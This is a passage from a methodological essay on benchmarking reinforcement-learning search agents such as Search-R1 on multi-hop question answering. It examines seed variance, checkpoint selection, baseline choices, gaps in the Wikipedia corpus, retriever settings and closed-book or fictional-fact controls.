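The second agent answers roughly 670 more of the 51,713 questions correctly but has the lower macro-average. Its deficit on Bamboogle is 12 questions, which costs it 1.4 points of macro-average, and without Bamboogle it would lead on both averages. (The second agent also trained for three times as many steps, so this says nothing about the rewards.)

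Weighting by question also introduces a bias, toward datasets with larger test sets. PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and TriviaQA together hold 74% of the questions only because their test sets are larger, and MuSiQue's long-chain questions barely affect the average. The macro-average is a reasonable choice for summarizing several kinds of question, but Bamboogle is too small to get a seventh of the weight. A paper can easily report the average with and without it.

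*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeSA, a method that first rewards an agent for retrieving text that contains the answer and only then for answering correctly. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DeSA averages 0.363 across seven datasets, against 0.336 for Search-R1. The paper highlights a "remarkable" gain of 11.5 points on Bamboogle, which supplies about 60% of the gain in the average. Without Bamboogle, the average gain falls from 2.8 points to 1.3. The Bamboogle gain has an unpaired interval of about ±11.2 points and is the largest of the seven, so chance probably contributed to it.

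### Training the same agent again

Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The three seeds in the Leiden study give an idea of how large that variation is, based on the macro-average of exact match for each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 steps.

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.030 |
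| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.052 |

Pooled over the three rewards, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.1 points. The difference between two single runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so a gap of five points would not be surprising. The 95% interval for an observed gain of two points would exclude zero only with about nine runs of each method, while a gain of four points would take about three runs of each. These figures are rough because they come from nine runs of one very small model. Larger models may vary less, but few papers train the same agent more than once.

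A lucky run can raise the scores on all datasets together, so a gain that appears on every dataset may still be due to chance. Under the exact-match reward, the agent trained with seed 42 beat the one trained with seed 43 on all seven datasets, although the two differed only in their seed and in which saved version the team picked.

Using the same seeds for each method can remove some of this variation. Scores with the two F1 rewards differ by no more than 1.0 point on any seed, although each varies by at least three points between seeds. Sharing seeds helps less with the exact-match reward, because its deficit relative to plain F1 still varies by more than five points between seeds.

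Readers need to know what varied to interpret error bars. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026) counts the searches that trained agents make, and its error bars show the standard deviation across eight model variants. The variants differ in size, starting model and training algorithm, so the bars don't show how much retraining one variant would change its results.

### Choosing the best saved version

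Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and researchers have to choose which one to report. The Leiden team saved one every ten steps, tested each on all seven datasets, and reported the one with the highest average. Each reported average is therefore the highest of about 18 to 31, and the questions used to choose the checkpoint are the same ones used for the reported test results.

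Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint raises the reported score even if the agent has stopped improving. If checkpoint scores varied independently around a constant level with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 18 would on average be 1.8 points too high, and the best of 31 about 2.1. The real effect is probably smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints are similar. Picking the best checkpoint also favours whichever method has the noisier training curve or more checkpoints to choose from.

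The researchers had no separate validation questions, and they warn in the paper that this selection inflates every score, perhaps unevenly. Of the three gaps between exact match and plain F1, they consider only the 6.9-point gap clearly larger than this inflation. The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint using questions held back from the training sets, or to decide in advance which training step to use.

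### Which Search-R1?

A new agent's gain also depends on the baseline's score, and "Search-R1 at 7 billion parameters" has at least four scores. Jin and colleagues report averages of 0.431 for the base model trained with PPO, 0.396 for the instruction-tuned model with GRPO, 0.385 for the instruction-tuned model with PPO, and 0.350 for the base model with GRPO. The highest and lowest differ by 8.1 points, which is more than most later papers claim to gain over Search-R1.

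Those papers use different rows as baselines. Wang and colleagues compare DeSA with a baseline of 0.396. Li and colleagues compare ReSeek with the scores that average 0.385. Xu and colleagues retrained Search-R1 and compare their improved version, Search-R1++, with their retrained baseline, which scored 0.403. The table shows how each gain changes if the baseline is the best published row instead. ReSeek's average here covers the seven standard datasets.

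| New agent (7B) | Average exact match | Search-R1 score used | Lead, in points | Lead over 0.431 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeSA | 0.418 | 0.396 | 2.2 | −1.3 |
| ReSeek | 0.423 | 0.385 | 3.7 | −0.9 |
| Search-R1++ | 0.442 | 0.403 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The right baseline depends on the claim, so it is not always the best row. DeSA starts from the instruction-tuned model and uses GRPO, so 0.396 is the fair comparison for its training method. That comparison does not show that DeSA is the best agent of its size, since the 0.431 agent scores higher on six of the seven datasets. ReSeek's choice is harder to defend because it also uses GRPO on instruction-tuned models but takes the PPO row as its baseline. Against the GRPO row, its lead falls from 3.7 points to 2.6 at 7 billion parameters and from 2.3 to 1.2 at 3 billion.

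ReSeek's table averages scores over eight datasets. The eighth is FictionalHot, on which every agent scores below 0.07. Including it lowers Search-R1's average from 0.385 to 0.342, which a reader could mistake for a failed reproduction.

Copying can also introduce errors. For the untrained method Search-o1 at 3 billion parameters, Li and colleagues give a Bamboogle score of 0.019, while Jin and colleagues give 0.320. The other six scores in the row are identical, so 0.019 is almost certainly a mistake. The mistake matters because Li and colleagues say that ReSeek excels on Bamboogle at both model sizes, but its score of 0.304 at 3 billion parameters is two correct answers short of the 0.320 that Jin and colleagues report for Search-o1.

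### Reproducing the baseline

Rerunning the baseline avoids copying errors but produces another score. Xu and colleagues say that they could not fully match the published results, and that other teams had the same difficulty. They call their model Qwen2.5-7B, which normally means the base version, for which the published PPO score is 0.431. Their score of 0.403 is 2.8 points lower, a difference that a second training run could produce.

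Some of the difference can arise without retraining. The Leiden team downloaded two 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agents and tested them with its own evaluation program and a compressed search index. One scored 2.4 points below its published average and the other 0.5 above. A two-point gain over a copied score could therefore come entirely from a different evaluation set-up, so researchers should at least test a new agent and its baseline with the same program.

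Xu and colleagues mix their own baseline results with copied ones when they compare Search-R1++ with earlier methods. The Search-R1 row is their own, but the row for reinforcement learning without search matches the one in the Search-R1 paper to the last digit. Their summary also describes the gains of Search-R1++ as relative improvements of 3.9% and 4.2%, but these figures are percentage points. The relative gains are about 10% and 15%.

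The Bamboogle column shows why the scoring program matters. Most of the team's own scores fit a test of 64 questions rather than 125. A loader that reads 64 questions at a time and discards an incomplete last batch would explain this, and would hardly change scores on the larger datasets. The team does not state how many questions it scored.

Three Bamboogle scores are exceptions because they aren't multiples of 1/64. Search-R1++ scores 0.448 with 7 billion parameters, which matches 56 correct answers out of 125. The scores of 0.162 and 0.135 at 3 billion parameters don't match a whole number of correct answers out of either 64 or 125. The final agent and its baseline may therefore have answered different Bamboogle questions. With 64 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 0.453 is ±12.2 points. About a third of the average gain from the team's new prompt comes from three Bamboogle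 answers.

Wang and colleagues' results have a similar problem on a smaller scale. None of the five Bamboogle scores for DeSA and its variants is a multiple of 1/125, though four are consistent with a set of 124 questions.

Most of the gains in the table above, which range from 2.2 to 3.9 points, are too large for the choice of test questions to explain. But training the same agent a second time could change its score by that much, if 7-billion-parameter agents vary as much as the Leiden ones. The evidence that training a search agent improves scores is stronger. The best 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent scored 12.7 points higher than single-pass retrieval, and the worst of the nine Leiden runs scored 0.249, up from 0.092 before training.

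## The document collection as part of the test

Changing the documents an agent can search can change its score by nearly ten points with no further training, compared with two or three points from a second training run. An exact-match score therefore depends on the agent, the corpus and the search tool together, and a comparison between two agents is hard to interpret if they searched different collections.

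### Missing documents in the 2018 Wikipedia

Zhao and colleagues searched the standard corpus, the 2018 Wikipedia, for the documents marked as evidence in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and found that 295,331 were missing. Of the 9,000 questions they used to train agents, 3,321 (37%) lacked evidence in the corpus.

Some of these questions still affected training. Under GRPO, an agent learns from a question only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. With the Search-R1 method and eight attempts per question, the agent answered 1,697 of the 3,321 correctly at least once. It got 831 of those right on every attempt, which left 866, about a tenth of the training set, with mixed results. The three other methods the team tried, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, had 890, 698 and 859 such questions.

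Zhao and colleagues attribute these successes mostly to guesses from memory and call the questions "inherently unanswerable" with this corpus. That description is a little too strong, because another passage may state the same fact. Some successes may also be luck. An agent that picks at random between two people in a comparison question has a 99% chance of getting both right and wrong answers over eight attempts, and training then rewards whatever it did in the attempts that happened to be right.

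The team added the missing documents to make a completed corpus, trained all four methods on both the original and completed versions, and tested every agent on both. The table gives exact match in percent over 4,125 questions from five datasets.

| Method | Trained and tested on completed corpus | Trained on 2018, tested on completed | Trained on completed, tested on 2018 | Trained and tested on 2018 |
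|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 36.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 42.6 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

When tested on the completed corpus, agents trained on the 2018 corpus scored 2.1 to 5.8 points lower than agents trained on the completed one, depending on the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues say that this gap exceeds the differences between training algorithms. That is true for agents trained on the 2018 corpus, whose scores are within 1.5 points of each other. But agents trained on the completed corpus differ by up to 4.9 points, which is more than GiGPO or Tree-GRPO lost by training on the 2018 corpus. The test corpus had a clearer effect, since agents trained on the completed corpus scored 8.6 to 9.6 points lower when they had to search the 2018 one.

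The ranking also changed. Search-R1 came first with the completed corpus and third with the 2018 one. However, the four scores in the last column span only 1.1 points, too little to rank methods that the team trained once each. It is more informative that the differences nearly disappeared. In the third column, agents trained on the completed corpus still differed by 4.9 points when tested on the 2018 one, so training with missing evidence made the methods look alike.

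As a control, the team removed every question with missing documents from the training set and trained again on each corpus. The two versions of each method then scored within about one point of each other. The paper's two tables for this experiment differ on which version scored higher, but the gaps are the same size. Whichever table is right, agents trained on the 2018 corpus scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher with over a third of their training questions removed, so the questions without evidence had apparently hurt training.

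### A different ceiling for each dataset

Suppose a share *m* of a dataset's test questions lack evidence in the corpus. Let *a* be the agent's exact match on the questions with evidence and *g* its exact match on those without. Then

score = (1 − *m*) × *a* + *m* × *g*

Better searching mainly raises *a*. Even if *a* reaches 1, the score can't exceed 1 − *m* + *m* × *g*. This ceiling differs between datasets because *m* does.

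Zhao and colleagues don't report how many documents are missing for each dataset, but their test scores allow a rough estimate. The table shows the average scores of the four agents trained on the completed corpus.

| Dataset | Tested on completed corpus | Tested on 2018 corpus | Loss, in points | Loss as share of first score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.5 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 33% |
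| HotpotQA | 54.8 | 47.0 | 7.8 | 14% |
| MuSiQue | 24.6 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 19% |
| PopQA | 42.6 | 39.7 | 2.9 | 7% |
| Bamboogle | 47.6 | 47.9 | −0.3 | −1% |

If questions with missing evidence are about as hard as the others, the last column is a lower limit on *m*, because agents still get some questions right without the evidence. In that case, at least a third of the 2WikiMultiHopQA test questions lack evidence in the 2018 corpus. The dataset appeared in 2020, so some of its questions may depend on articles written after the corpus was made.

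These ceilings distort comparisons between in-domain and out-of-domain scores. The training questions here came from the first three datasets, not from PopQA or Bamboogle. With the completed corpus, the agent trained by the Search-R1 method averages 51.8% in-domain and 44.9% out-of-domain, a gap of 6.9 points. With the 2018 corpus, the same agent has a gap of −5.2 points. A reader who saw only one of these results might conclude that the training had transferred poorly or remarkably well, depending on which corpus was used.

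Missing documents affect training gains less, because the agent and its baseline search the same incomplete collection, but they can still distort them. In the original Search-R1 experiments, where 2WikiMultiHopQA was out-of-domain, the best 7-billion-parameter agent's gain on that dataset equaled 19% of the baseline's errors. Some of those errors were on questions whose evidence no search could have found, so this figure probably understates the agent's improvement on the other questions.

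### Whether the completed corpus is too easy

One objection to the completed corpus is that it is biased towards useful pages, unlike a real search engine. Zhao and colleagues added the documents that the questions need, but not all the other pages missing from the 2018 Wikipedia, which would have competed with them in the search results.

Their control shows that the completed corpus is no better for training once every question has its evidence, so the training effect came from the missing documents and not from another difference between the two collections. But the control can't show whether the completed corpus makes the test too easy, because the team tested all the control agents on that corpus.

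An experiment by Kabra and colleagues suggests how much competing documents might lower scores. They normally give each of their six test sets its own small corpus, made of the supporting paragraphs and some distractors (for one set, whole Wikipedia articles). For the experiment, they pooled all six into one index, which was between 1.5 and 44 times as large as the separate ones and contained near-duplicates with conflicting facts. The average F1 of their trained 7-billion-parameter agent fell from 48.4 to 46.5. The pooled index still doesn't cover all of Wikipedia, but a loss of about two points is small compared with the 22.6-point difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Adding a random sample of other missing pages to the completed corpus would test the objection directly.

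### The retriever and the number of passages

A document can be in the corpus and still never reach the agent. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately with each of four search tools over the 2018 Wikipedia. One tool returned random passages, and another, BM25, ranked passages by the words they shared with the query. The other two used the dense retriever E5, one with an exact index and one with an approximate index, which saves time by not comparing the query with every passage. The table shows each agent's exact match score when tested with the tool it was trained with.

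| Search tool | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average of seven |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random passages | 0.237 | 0.177 | 0.217 | 0.269 | 0.241 |
| BM25 | 0.341 | 0.322 | 0.404 | 0.370 | 0.352 |
| E5, approximate | 0.468 | 0.366 | 0.372 | 0.287 | 0.379 |
| E5, exact | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.433 | 0.382 | 0.430 |

The approximate index lowered scores by 5.1 points on average, although the retriever and corpus were the same. A paper that mentions only "E5 over the 2018 Wikipedia" therefore leaves out a detail that changed scores by more than most reported improvements do.

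Which search tool scores higher also depends on the dataset. BM25 has a lower average than approximate E5 but beats it on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, probably because those questions name people and films whose articles are easy to find by keyword. All four agents trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but not on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With BM25, the score is 2.9 points lower on Natural Questions than on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but with approximate E5 it is 18.1 points higher. Here too, an apparent failure to generalise can come from the search tool.

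The number of passages per query also matters. In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained agents with one, three or five passages and got average scores of 0.375, 0.431 and 0.400. Going from three to five lowered the average by less than one point on the single-hop datasets but by about five on the multi-hop ones. They suspect that the extra passages were mostly irrelevant and made the agent rely less on search results. However, the standard set-up cuts retrieved text at 500 tokens, and a passage has up to about 200. If that limit stayed in place, the fourth and fifth passages would rarely have reached the agent, and the drop may instead be ordinary variation between training runs.

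### A better search tool at test time

Researchers sometimes train with one search tool and test with a better one. In their empirical study, Jin and colleagues tested three of their agents on Bamboogle with each tool and with Google.

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Tested with approximate E5 | Tested with exact E5 | Tested with Google |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.424 | 0.496 |
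| E5, approximate | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.528 |
| E5, exact | 0.312 | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.560 |

The search tool used at test time affected the score much more than the one used in training. The agent trained with BM25 scored 0.280 when tested with BM25, but with exact E5 it did as well as the agent trained with exact E5. An agent can therefore score poorly because of its search tool and improve as soon as it gets a better one, at least on these 125 questions.

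Kabra and colleagues test with a stronger retriever than they train with, and also allow 20 turns instead of 10 and four times as much text. They argue that this better shows what each agent can do, and they use the same set-up for every agent. But the stronger set-up helped one agent more than another. It added an average of 3.4 points of F1 to their 3-billion-parameter agent trained on invented people, and 1.6 points to the one trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The first agent trails by 1.3 points with the weaker set-up and leads by 0.5 with the stronger one. Both margins are small and come from one training seed, but because the order reverses, it is unclear which agent is better overall.

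### Turn limits and call formats

Allowing more searches helps only if the agent has learned to use them. Zhao and colleagues varied the maximum number of search turns in training and testing. An agent trained by the Search-R1 method with a limit of four turns scored 49.5% when tested with a limit of either four or 32. One trained with a limit of eight scored 44.3% when tested with eight but only 21.0% with four. It used four turns on average, so the lower limit often stopped it before it could answer. GiGPO's agent, which averaged 1.4 turns, scored about 43.4% with either four or eight. Testing published agents under the same limit can therefore penalise those trained with a higher one.

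The best method also depended on the turn limit. Of Search-R1, GiGPO and IGPO, Search-R1 performed best when training and testing both allowed four turns, IGPO performed best at eight and 32, and GiGPO performed best at 16.

The format of a search call changed the results just as much. In the Search-R1 format, the model writes its query between two tags. In the Hermes format, which Qwen3-8B had already been trained to use, the model writes a structured function call. The table gives the average exact match of agents trained from Qwen3-8B with each format.

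| Method | Hermes format | Search-R1 format |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 42.4 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 45.4 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 44.9 |

The Search-R1 method fell from first to last when Zhao and colleagues switched to the Search-R1 format. They conclude that instruction-tuned models do better with the familiar format, which was true in six of their eight comparisons across two models. The untuned base model could not reliably write valid Hermes calls, and training it with them failed completely.

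Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the Hermes format may also have given the agents a more capable search tool. The team's prompts show that a Hermes call can contain a list of queries and specify how many documents to return, while the Search-R1 format allows one query per turn. Four turns with Hermes could therefore include more than four queries.

### Live web search or a fixed corpus

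The seven earlier projects that Li and colleagues compared used three kinds of document collection: the 2018 Wikipedia, a 2019 Wikipedia and the live internet. In a rare comparison of one agent on two of these collections, R1-Searcher scored nearly ten points higher on Bamboogle when it searched the live internet through Google instead of the 2019 Wikipedia.

Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarise the web pages but not the local search results, so the summaries may account for part of the gain. Better search results probably matter too, since all three agents that Jin and colleagues tested on Bamboogle gained 7 to 14 points when Google replaced exact E5. The benefit also depends on the questions. Switching from exact E5 to Google raised the average score from 0.259 to 0.582 on a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only from 0.295 to 0.313 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level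 science questions.

Live search is closer to how people would use such an agent. It covers recent events and subjects outside Wikipedia, and it exposes the agent to pages that are badly written, repetitive or wrong. An agent that does well only on 100-word encyclopedia passages may have little practical use.

Nobody can exactly repeat a test that uses web search, because pages change and search companies alter their rankings without announcing it. Two agents tested a month apart may have had different evidence. Researchers also can't count the missing documents the way Zhao and colleagues did, so it is hard to tell whether the agent or the search engine caused a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues left web search out of their study because the fees for roughly 100 experiments were too high.

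Saving every page that the search engine returned would let others check an agent's answers later, but it would not help test a new agent that sends different queries. A fixed corpus is better for comparing training methods, if someone has checked that it contains the evidence and enough misleading pages to make the search realistic. A live test of the same agents can then show whether they rank in the same order on the open web.

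## Right answers reached without the intended search

Even if the corpus contains all the evidence, an agent can match the gold answer without doing the search the question was designed to require. It can recall or guess the answer, skip some of the intended steps, or find a web page that contains the test question and its answer. Detecting each of these requires a separate test.

### Answering with the search tool switched off

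The basic control for memory is the closed-book score, which is the model's score on the same questions without search. If it is close to zero, memory can't explain a high score with search. A higher closed-book score only sets limits on the share of the agent's right answers that the model also gets right without search. If *c* is the closed-book score and *s* is the agent's score, the share of all questions answered correctly both ways is between *c* + *s* − 1 and the smaller of *c* and *s*. Dividing these two values by *s* gives the limits.

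The table applies this to exact-match scores that Li and colleagues list for 7-billion-parameter agents trained from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5. The closed-book model was trained with reinforcement learning to answer without a search tool. It is a better control than a model without this training, which loses points for the format of its answers.

| Dataset | Closed-book | Search-R1 | Difference, in points | Most of Search-R1's right answers that were available closed-book |
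|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 0.270 | 0.393 | 12.3 | 69% |
| TriviaQA | 0.537 | 0.610 | 7.3 | 88% |
| PopQA | 0.199 | 0.397 | 19.8 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | 0.237 | 0.370 | 13.3 | 64% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.292 | 0.414 | 12.2 | 71% |
| MuSiQue | 0.072 | 0.146 | 7.4 | 49% |
| Bamboogle | 0.293 | 0.368 | 7.5 | 80% |
| FictionalHot | 0.003 | 0.034 | 3.1 | 9% |

On TriviaQA, the closed-book model also correctly answers between 24% and 88% of the questions Search-R1 gets right. On the other datasets, the lower limit is zero. These ranges are wide because averages don't show which questions each model got right. Per-question results would replace each range with one number, but that number would only show what a model can recall, since Search-R1 may look up a fact it already knew.

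Closed-book scores also include lucky guesses. On TriviaQA, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 0.408 without search and the 3-billion-parameter model scores 0.288, as one would expect if larger models store more facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they score 0.250 and 0.244, probably because many of the questions ask for a comparison between two people or things. Of the 500 questions that Kabra and colleagues use from this dataset, 231 are comparisons of some kind, so guessing between two options on those alone would score about 0.23. The agent that Jin and colleagues trained with random passages scored 0.269 on the same dataset. A score of 0.25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA is therefore close to what an agent can get with no evidence and little knowledge.

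### Invented facts in the test

Agents can't answer FictionalHot questions from memory, because the people and things in them are invented. In one question, "Lila Starling" replaces Taylor Swift, and the document added to the corpus gives 2007 as the release year of her album. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent scored 0.034 on these questions, compared with 0.146 to 0.610 on the seven real datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that FictionalHot measures retrieval and reasoning more cleanly, because high scores on the real datasets may partly reflect memorised facts.

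Memory alone can't explain a fall that large. Search added between 7 and 20 points to the closed-book score on the real datasets but only 3 on FictionalHot, where the agents could answer almost nothing without search and so had far more room to improve. Either the agents search much worse when names are unfamiliar, or something about the test keeps their scores low.

The search tool may rarely return the inserted documents. If the sample took 10% of each test set, about 56% of the questions come from the three mainly single-hop datasets. A single search for Lila Starling should be enough to answer a question about her album, but single-pass retrieval scored 0.012.

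The 7-billion-parameter ReSeek agent scored 0.061 when it could search the inserted documents and 0.059 when it used Google, which doesn't have them. Li and colleagues treat the similar scores as expected, since the real web has no information about invented people. But an agent that loses its only source of answers should fall to the closed-book level of about 0.003. The inserted documents seem to have contributed almost nothing, and it is unclear where the score of about 0.06 came from. The paper's main text gives the training set as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while an appendix calls it "hot_benchmark". If the training set included fictional questions, the agent may have learned some of the answers from it.

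By contrast, ReSeek agents trained with PPO from the base models scored 0.388 at 7 billion parameters and 0.291 at 3 billion, while the six other versions in the same table scored between 0.050 and 0.061. If the two high scores are correct, agents can find the documents and match the answers. The scores may be misprints, although the paper's averages include them.

Strict matching could lower the scores further, because a rewritten question may have only one accepted wording of its answer. It is unlikely to be the main cause, since exact match still accepts a good share of right answers on the real datasets.

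Li and colleagues don't report how often the inserted document appears among the three returned passages, or how well the same model answers with that document already in its prompt. Those two measurements would resolve most of this uncertainty. FictionalHot shows that these models can't answer its questions from memory, but it is weak evidence about how much of Search-R1's score on real questions comes from memory. Li and colleagues attribute the near-identical scores of small and large ReSeek agents to the test measuring pure reasoning, but the scores could equally be close because almost every system fails the test.

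### Invented facts in the training

In PhantomEnvironments, Kabra and colleagues reverse the design by training agents in a fictional world and testing them mostly on real questions. The world has 1,000 people, who are grouped into 100 family trees and linked by friendships. A program writes one article per person from a template and generates questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?", with up to seven relations in a chain. The program computes the gold answers from its own records, so no person or language model has to write or check them.

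The team trained four models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters on about 55,000 of these questions. For comparison, it trained the same models on 55,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with the same search tool and algorithm. The tests included three standard multi-hop datasets and FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that need 2 to 15 steps through Wikipedia as of June 2023. They also included SynthWorlds, which has matching versions of its questions with real and invented names. The table gives token F1 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from one training run on each set of questions.

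| Test set | No training | Trained on fictional world | Trained on real questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |
| Average | 25.5 | 48.6 | 50.7 |

Training on fictional questions produced about 91% of the average gain from training on real ones. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fictional questions produced a slightly larger gain than real ones, 20.7 points versus 20.2.

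A gain on HotpotQA after training in a fictional world is stronger evidence of transfer than an ordinary out-of-domain score. Some of MuSiQue's questions come from Natural Questions, so an agent trained on Natural Questions may meet the same facts again when tested on MuSiQue. Training in a fictional world can't teach an agent any fact that helps on HotpotQA, so the gain must come from a procedure or habit it learned.

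Part of that habit may be answer style. Both kinds of training reward short answers in the right tags and valid search calls, and the comparison doesn't include an agent that learned only these. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 16.8 to 55.8 on HotpotQA, and its low starting score suggests that it often got the format wrong before training. There is also some evidence of search skill. The Qwen agents learned to search more often when a question had more steps, and they did as well in a newly generated world of the same size as in the one they trained in.

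Kabra and colleagues think that agents trained on real data score higher on the older datasets because this training lets them use memorised facts. In their closed-book check, however, training on real questions didn't noticeably increase the number of facts the model knew. On PopQA, scored by cover match without search, the 7-billion-parameter model got 16.5% before training, 16.7% after training on fictional data and 16.4% after training on real data. The model trained on real data may have learned to rely more on facts it already had, or it may have become used to the way HotpotQA words its questions and answers. HotpotQA supplied some of the real training questions, and the advantage of training on real data is largest there.

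The two versions of SynthWorlds help separate these explanations. They have the same structure, so a model that scores higher with real names is probably using information about them stored in its weights. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 8.0 points higher with real names. The gap is 9.4 points after training on real data and −1.5 after training on fictional data. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kabra and colleagues report corresponding gaps of 8%, 11% and 0%.

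The gap didn't close for every model. Averaged over two training runs, the gap after fictional training was 3.8 points for Llama, down from 4.8, and 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini, up from 7.0, though these changes are within the margin of error. Fictional training may also help with invented names specifically, because the agents have seen so many of them. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained on the fictional world leads on FRAMES, which uses real names, but trails on the real-name version of SynthWorlds. For this model, the paper's claim that fictional training transfers better to newer tests therefore holds for two of the three.

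### Facts newer than the model

Another way to keep a model from answering from memory is to ask about events that happened after its training. *LiveBrowseComp* does this with much larger models than the rest of this literature uses, ranging from 230 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters where the size is public. It starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that people wrote to require long web searches. Without any tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of them right in at least one of four attempts.

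To test what agents do when search can't help, the researchers then took a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection and removed every document that supported an answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models averaged 26.1% with no search tool and 6.2% when they could search this collection. The researchers say the underlying problem is that agents guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it, which they call intrinsic knowledge dependence.

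The drop is also what we would expect from an agent that answers only from evidence, since it should stop giving a remembered answer when it finds no support for it. An agent that relied entirely on memory would have stayed at 26.1%. The experiment shows that misleading documents can lead agents to abandon right answers, which is a different weakness from reaching right answers without the intended search.

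The search records support the researchers' view more directly. In more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search did return supporting evidence, agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Guessing and then checking can be a sensible way to search, but only if the model already knows enough to make a good guess.

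The new benchmark has 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. They left out widely reported events because models might have picked these up from late training updates. All the tested models scored below 2% without search. With search, eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Scores dropped by 13.8 to 35.8 points, with a mean of 28.6, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 25 to 40.

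To check that the new questions aren't simply harder, the researchers had people attempt both sets using web search. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is a good control for how hard the questions are for people, but recent and obscure pages may still be harder for an agent's tools to find or open. The drops also don't closely follow closed-book scores. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar closed-book scores in the document-removal experiment, 23.3% and 22.5%, but they fell by 34.1 and 23.1 points. Memory probably explains only part of the drop.

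The protection is also temporary, because a model trained next year may be trained on text about the same events. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the closed-book test for each new model.

### Facts from a parallel world

*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking 1,608 questions about imaginary future events involving real footballers, singers, companies and products. A language model writes each question, a list of the facts needed to answer it, and the answer. During the test, another model, Qwen3-235B, acts as the search engine and writes news snippets based on those facts.

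This set-up lets researchers test reading and searching separately. When Chen and colleagues put all the facts in the prompt, eight models got between 67% and 91% of the questions right. When the same models had to search without guidance, the best, a 32-billion-parameter agent called MindWatcher, got 38.6%. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 91.0% to 18.4%, and it found on average only 12.3% of the facts. It clearly had more trouble finding the evidence than reading it.

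However, the simulated engine returns a fact only if the query is about one thing, such as a single player's goals in one season. A query that combines several things gets four vague results, even where a real search engine might return a useful page. When the prompt explained how to write suitable queries, Qwen3-32B's score rose to 27.2%, and that of Tongyi DeepResearch, another search agent, rose from 7.4% to 19.1%. The low scores are therefore partly due to unfamiliarity with the engine's rule.

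Agents can also answer questions about invented facts correctly with incomplete evidence. Gemini-3-Pro found an average of 6.4% of the facts per question, so it can have found all of them for at most 6.4% of the questions. It answered 18.4% correctly, so at least 12 points of its score must have come from questions for which it hadn't found all the facts. GPT-5 found 19.2% of the facts and answered 33.2% of the questions correctly, so at least 14 points of its score came from such questions. Some questions may not have needed every listed fact, but many ask for a comparison or a decision, where a guess has a fair chance of being right.

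### Skipping a step

Multi-hop questions are supposed to require every step in a chain of reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "disconnected reasoning" for reaching the answer without connecting the steps. As before, let *p* be the probability of getting any one step right, so that all *k* steps succeed with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Let *r* be the probability of getting the last step right without the answers to the earlier ones. Adding steps lowers *p*<sup>*k*</sup> but doesn't change *r*. The table shows the effect for *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.4.

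| Steps | All steps in order | Last step only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With three or more steps, a model that answers only the last step gets more right answers than one that works through the whole chain, so a reward based only on the final answer would train an agent to skip the earlier steps. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted *r*, the chance of answering the last step alone, to be smaller than *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, the chance of answering all *k* steps correctly. They built MuSiQue's filters to remove questions whose last step was too easy to answer without the earlier ones.

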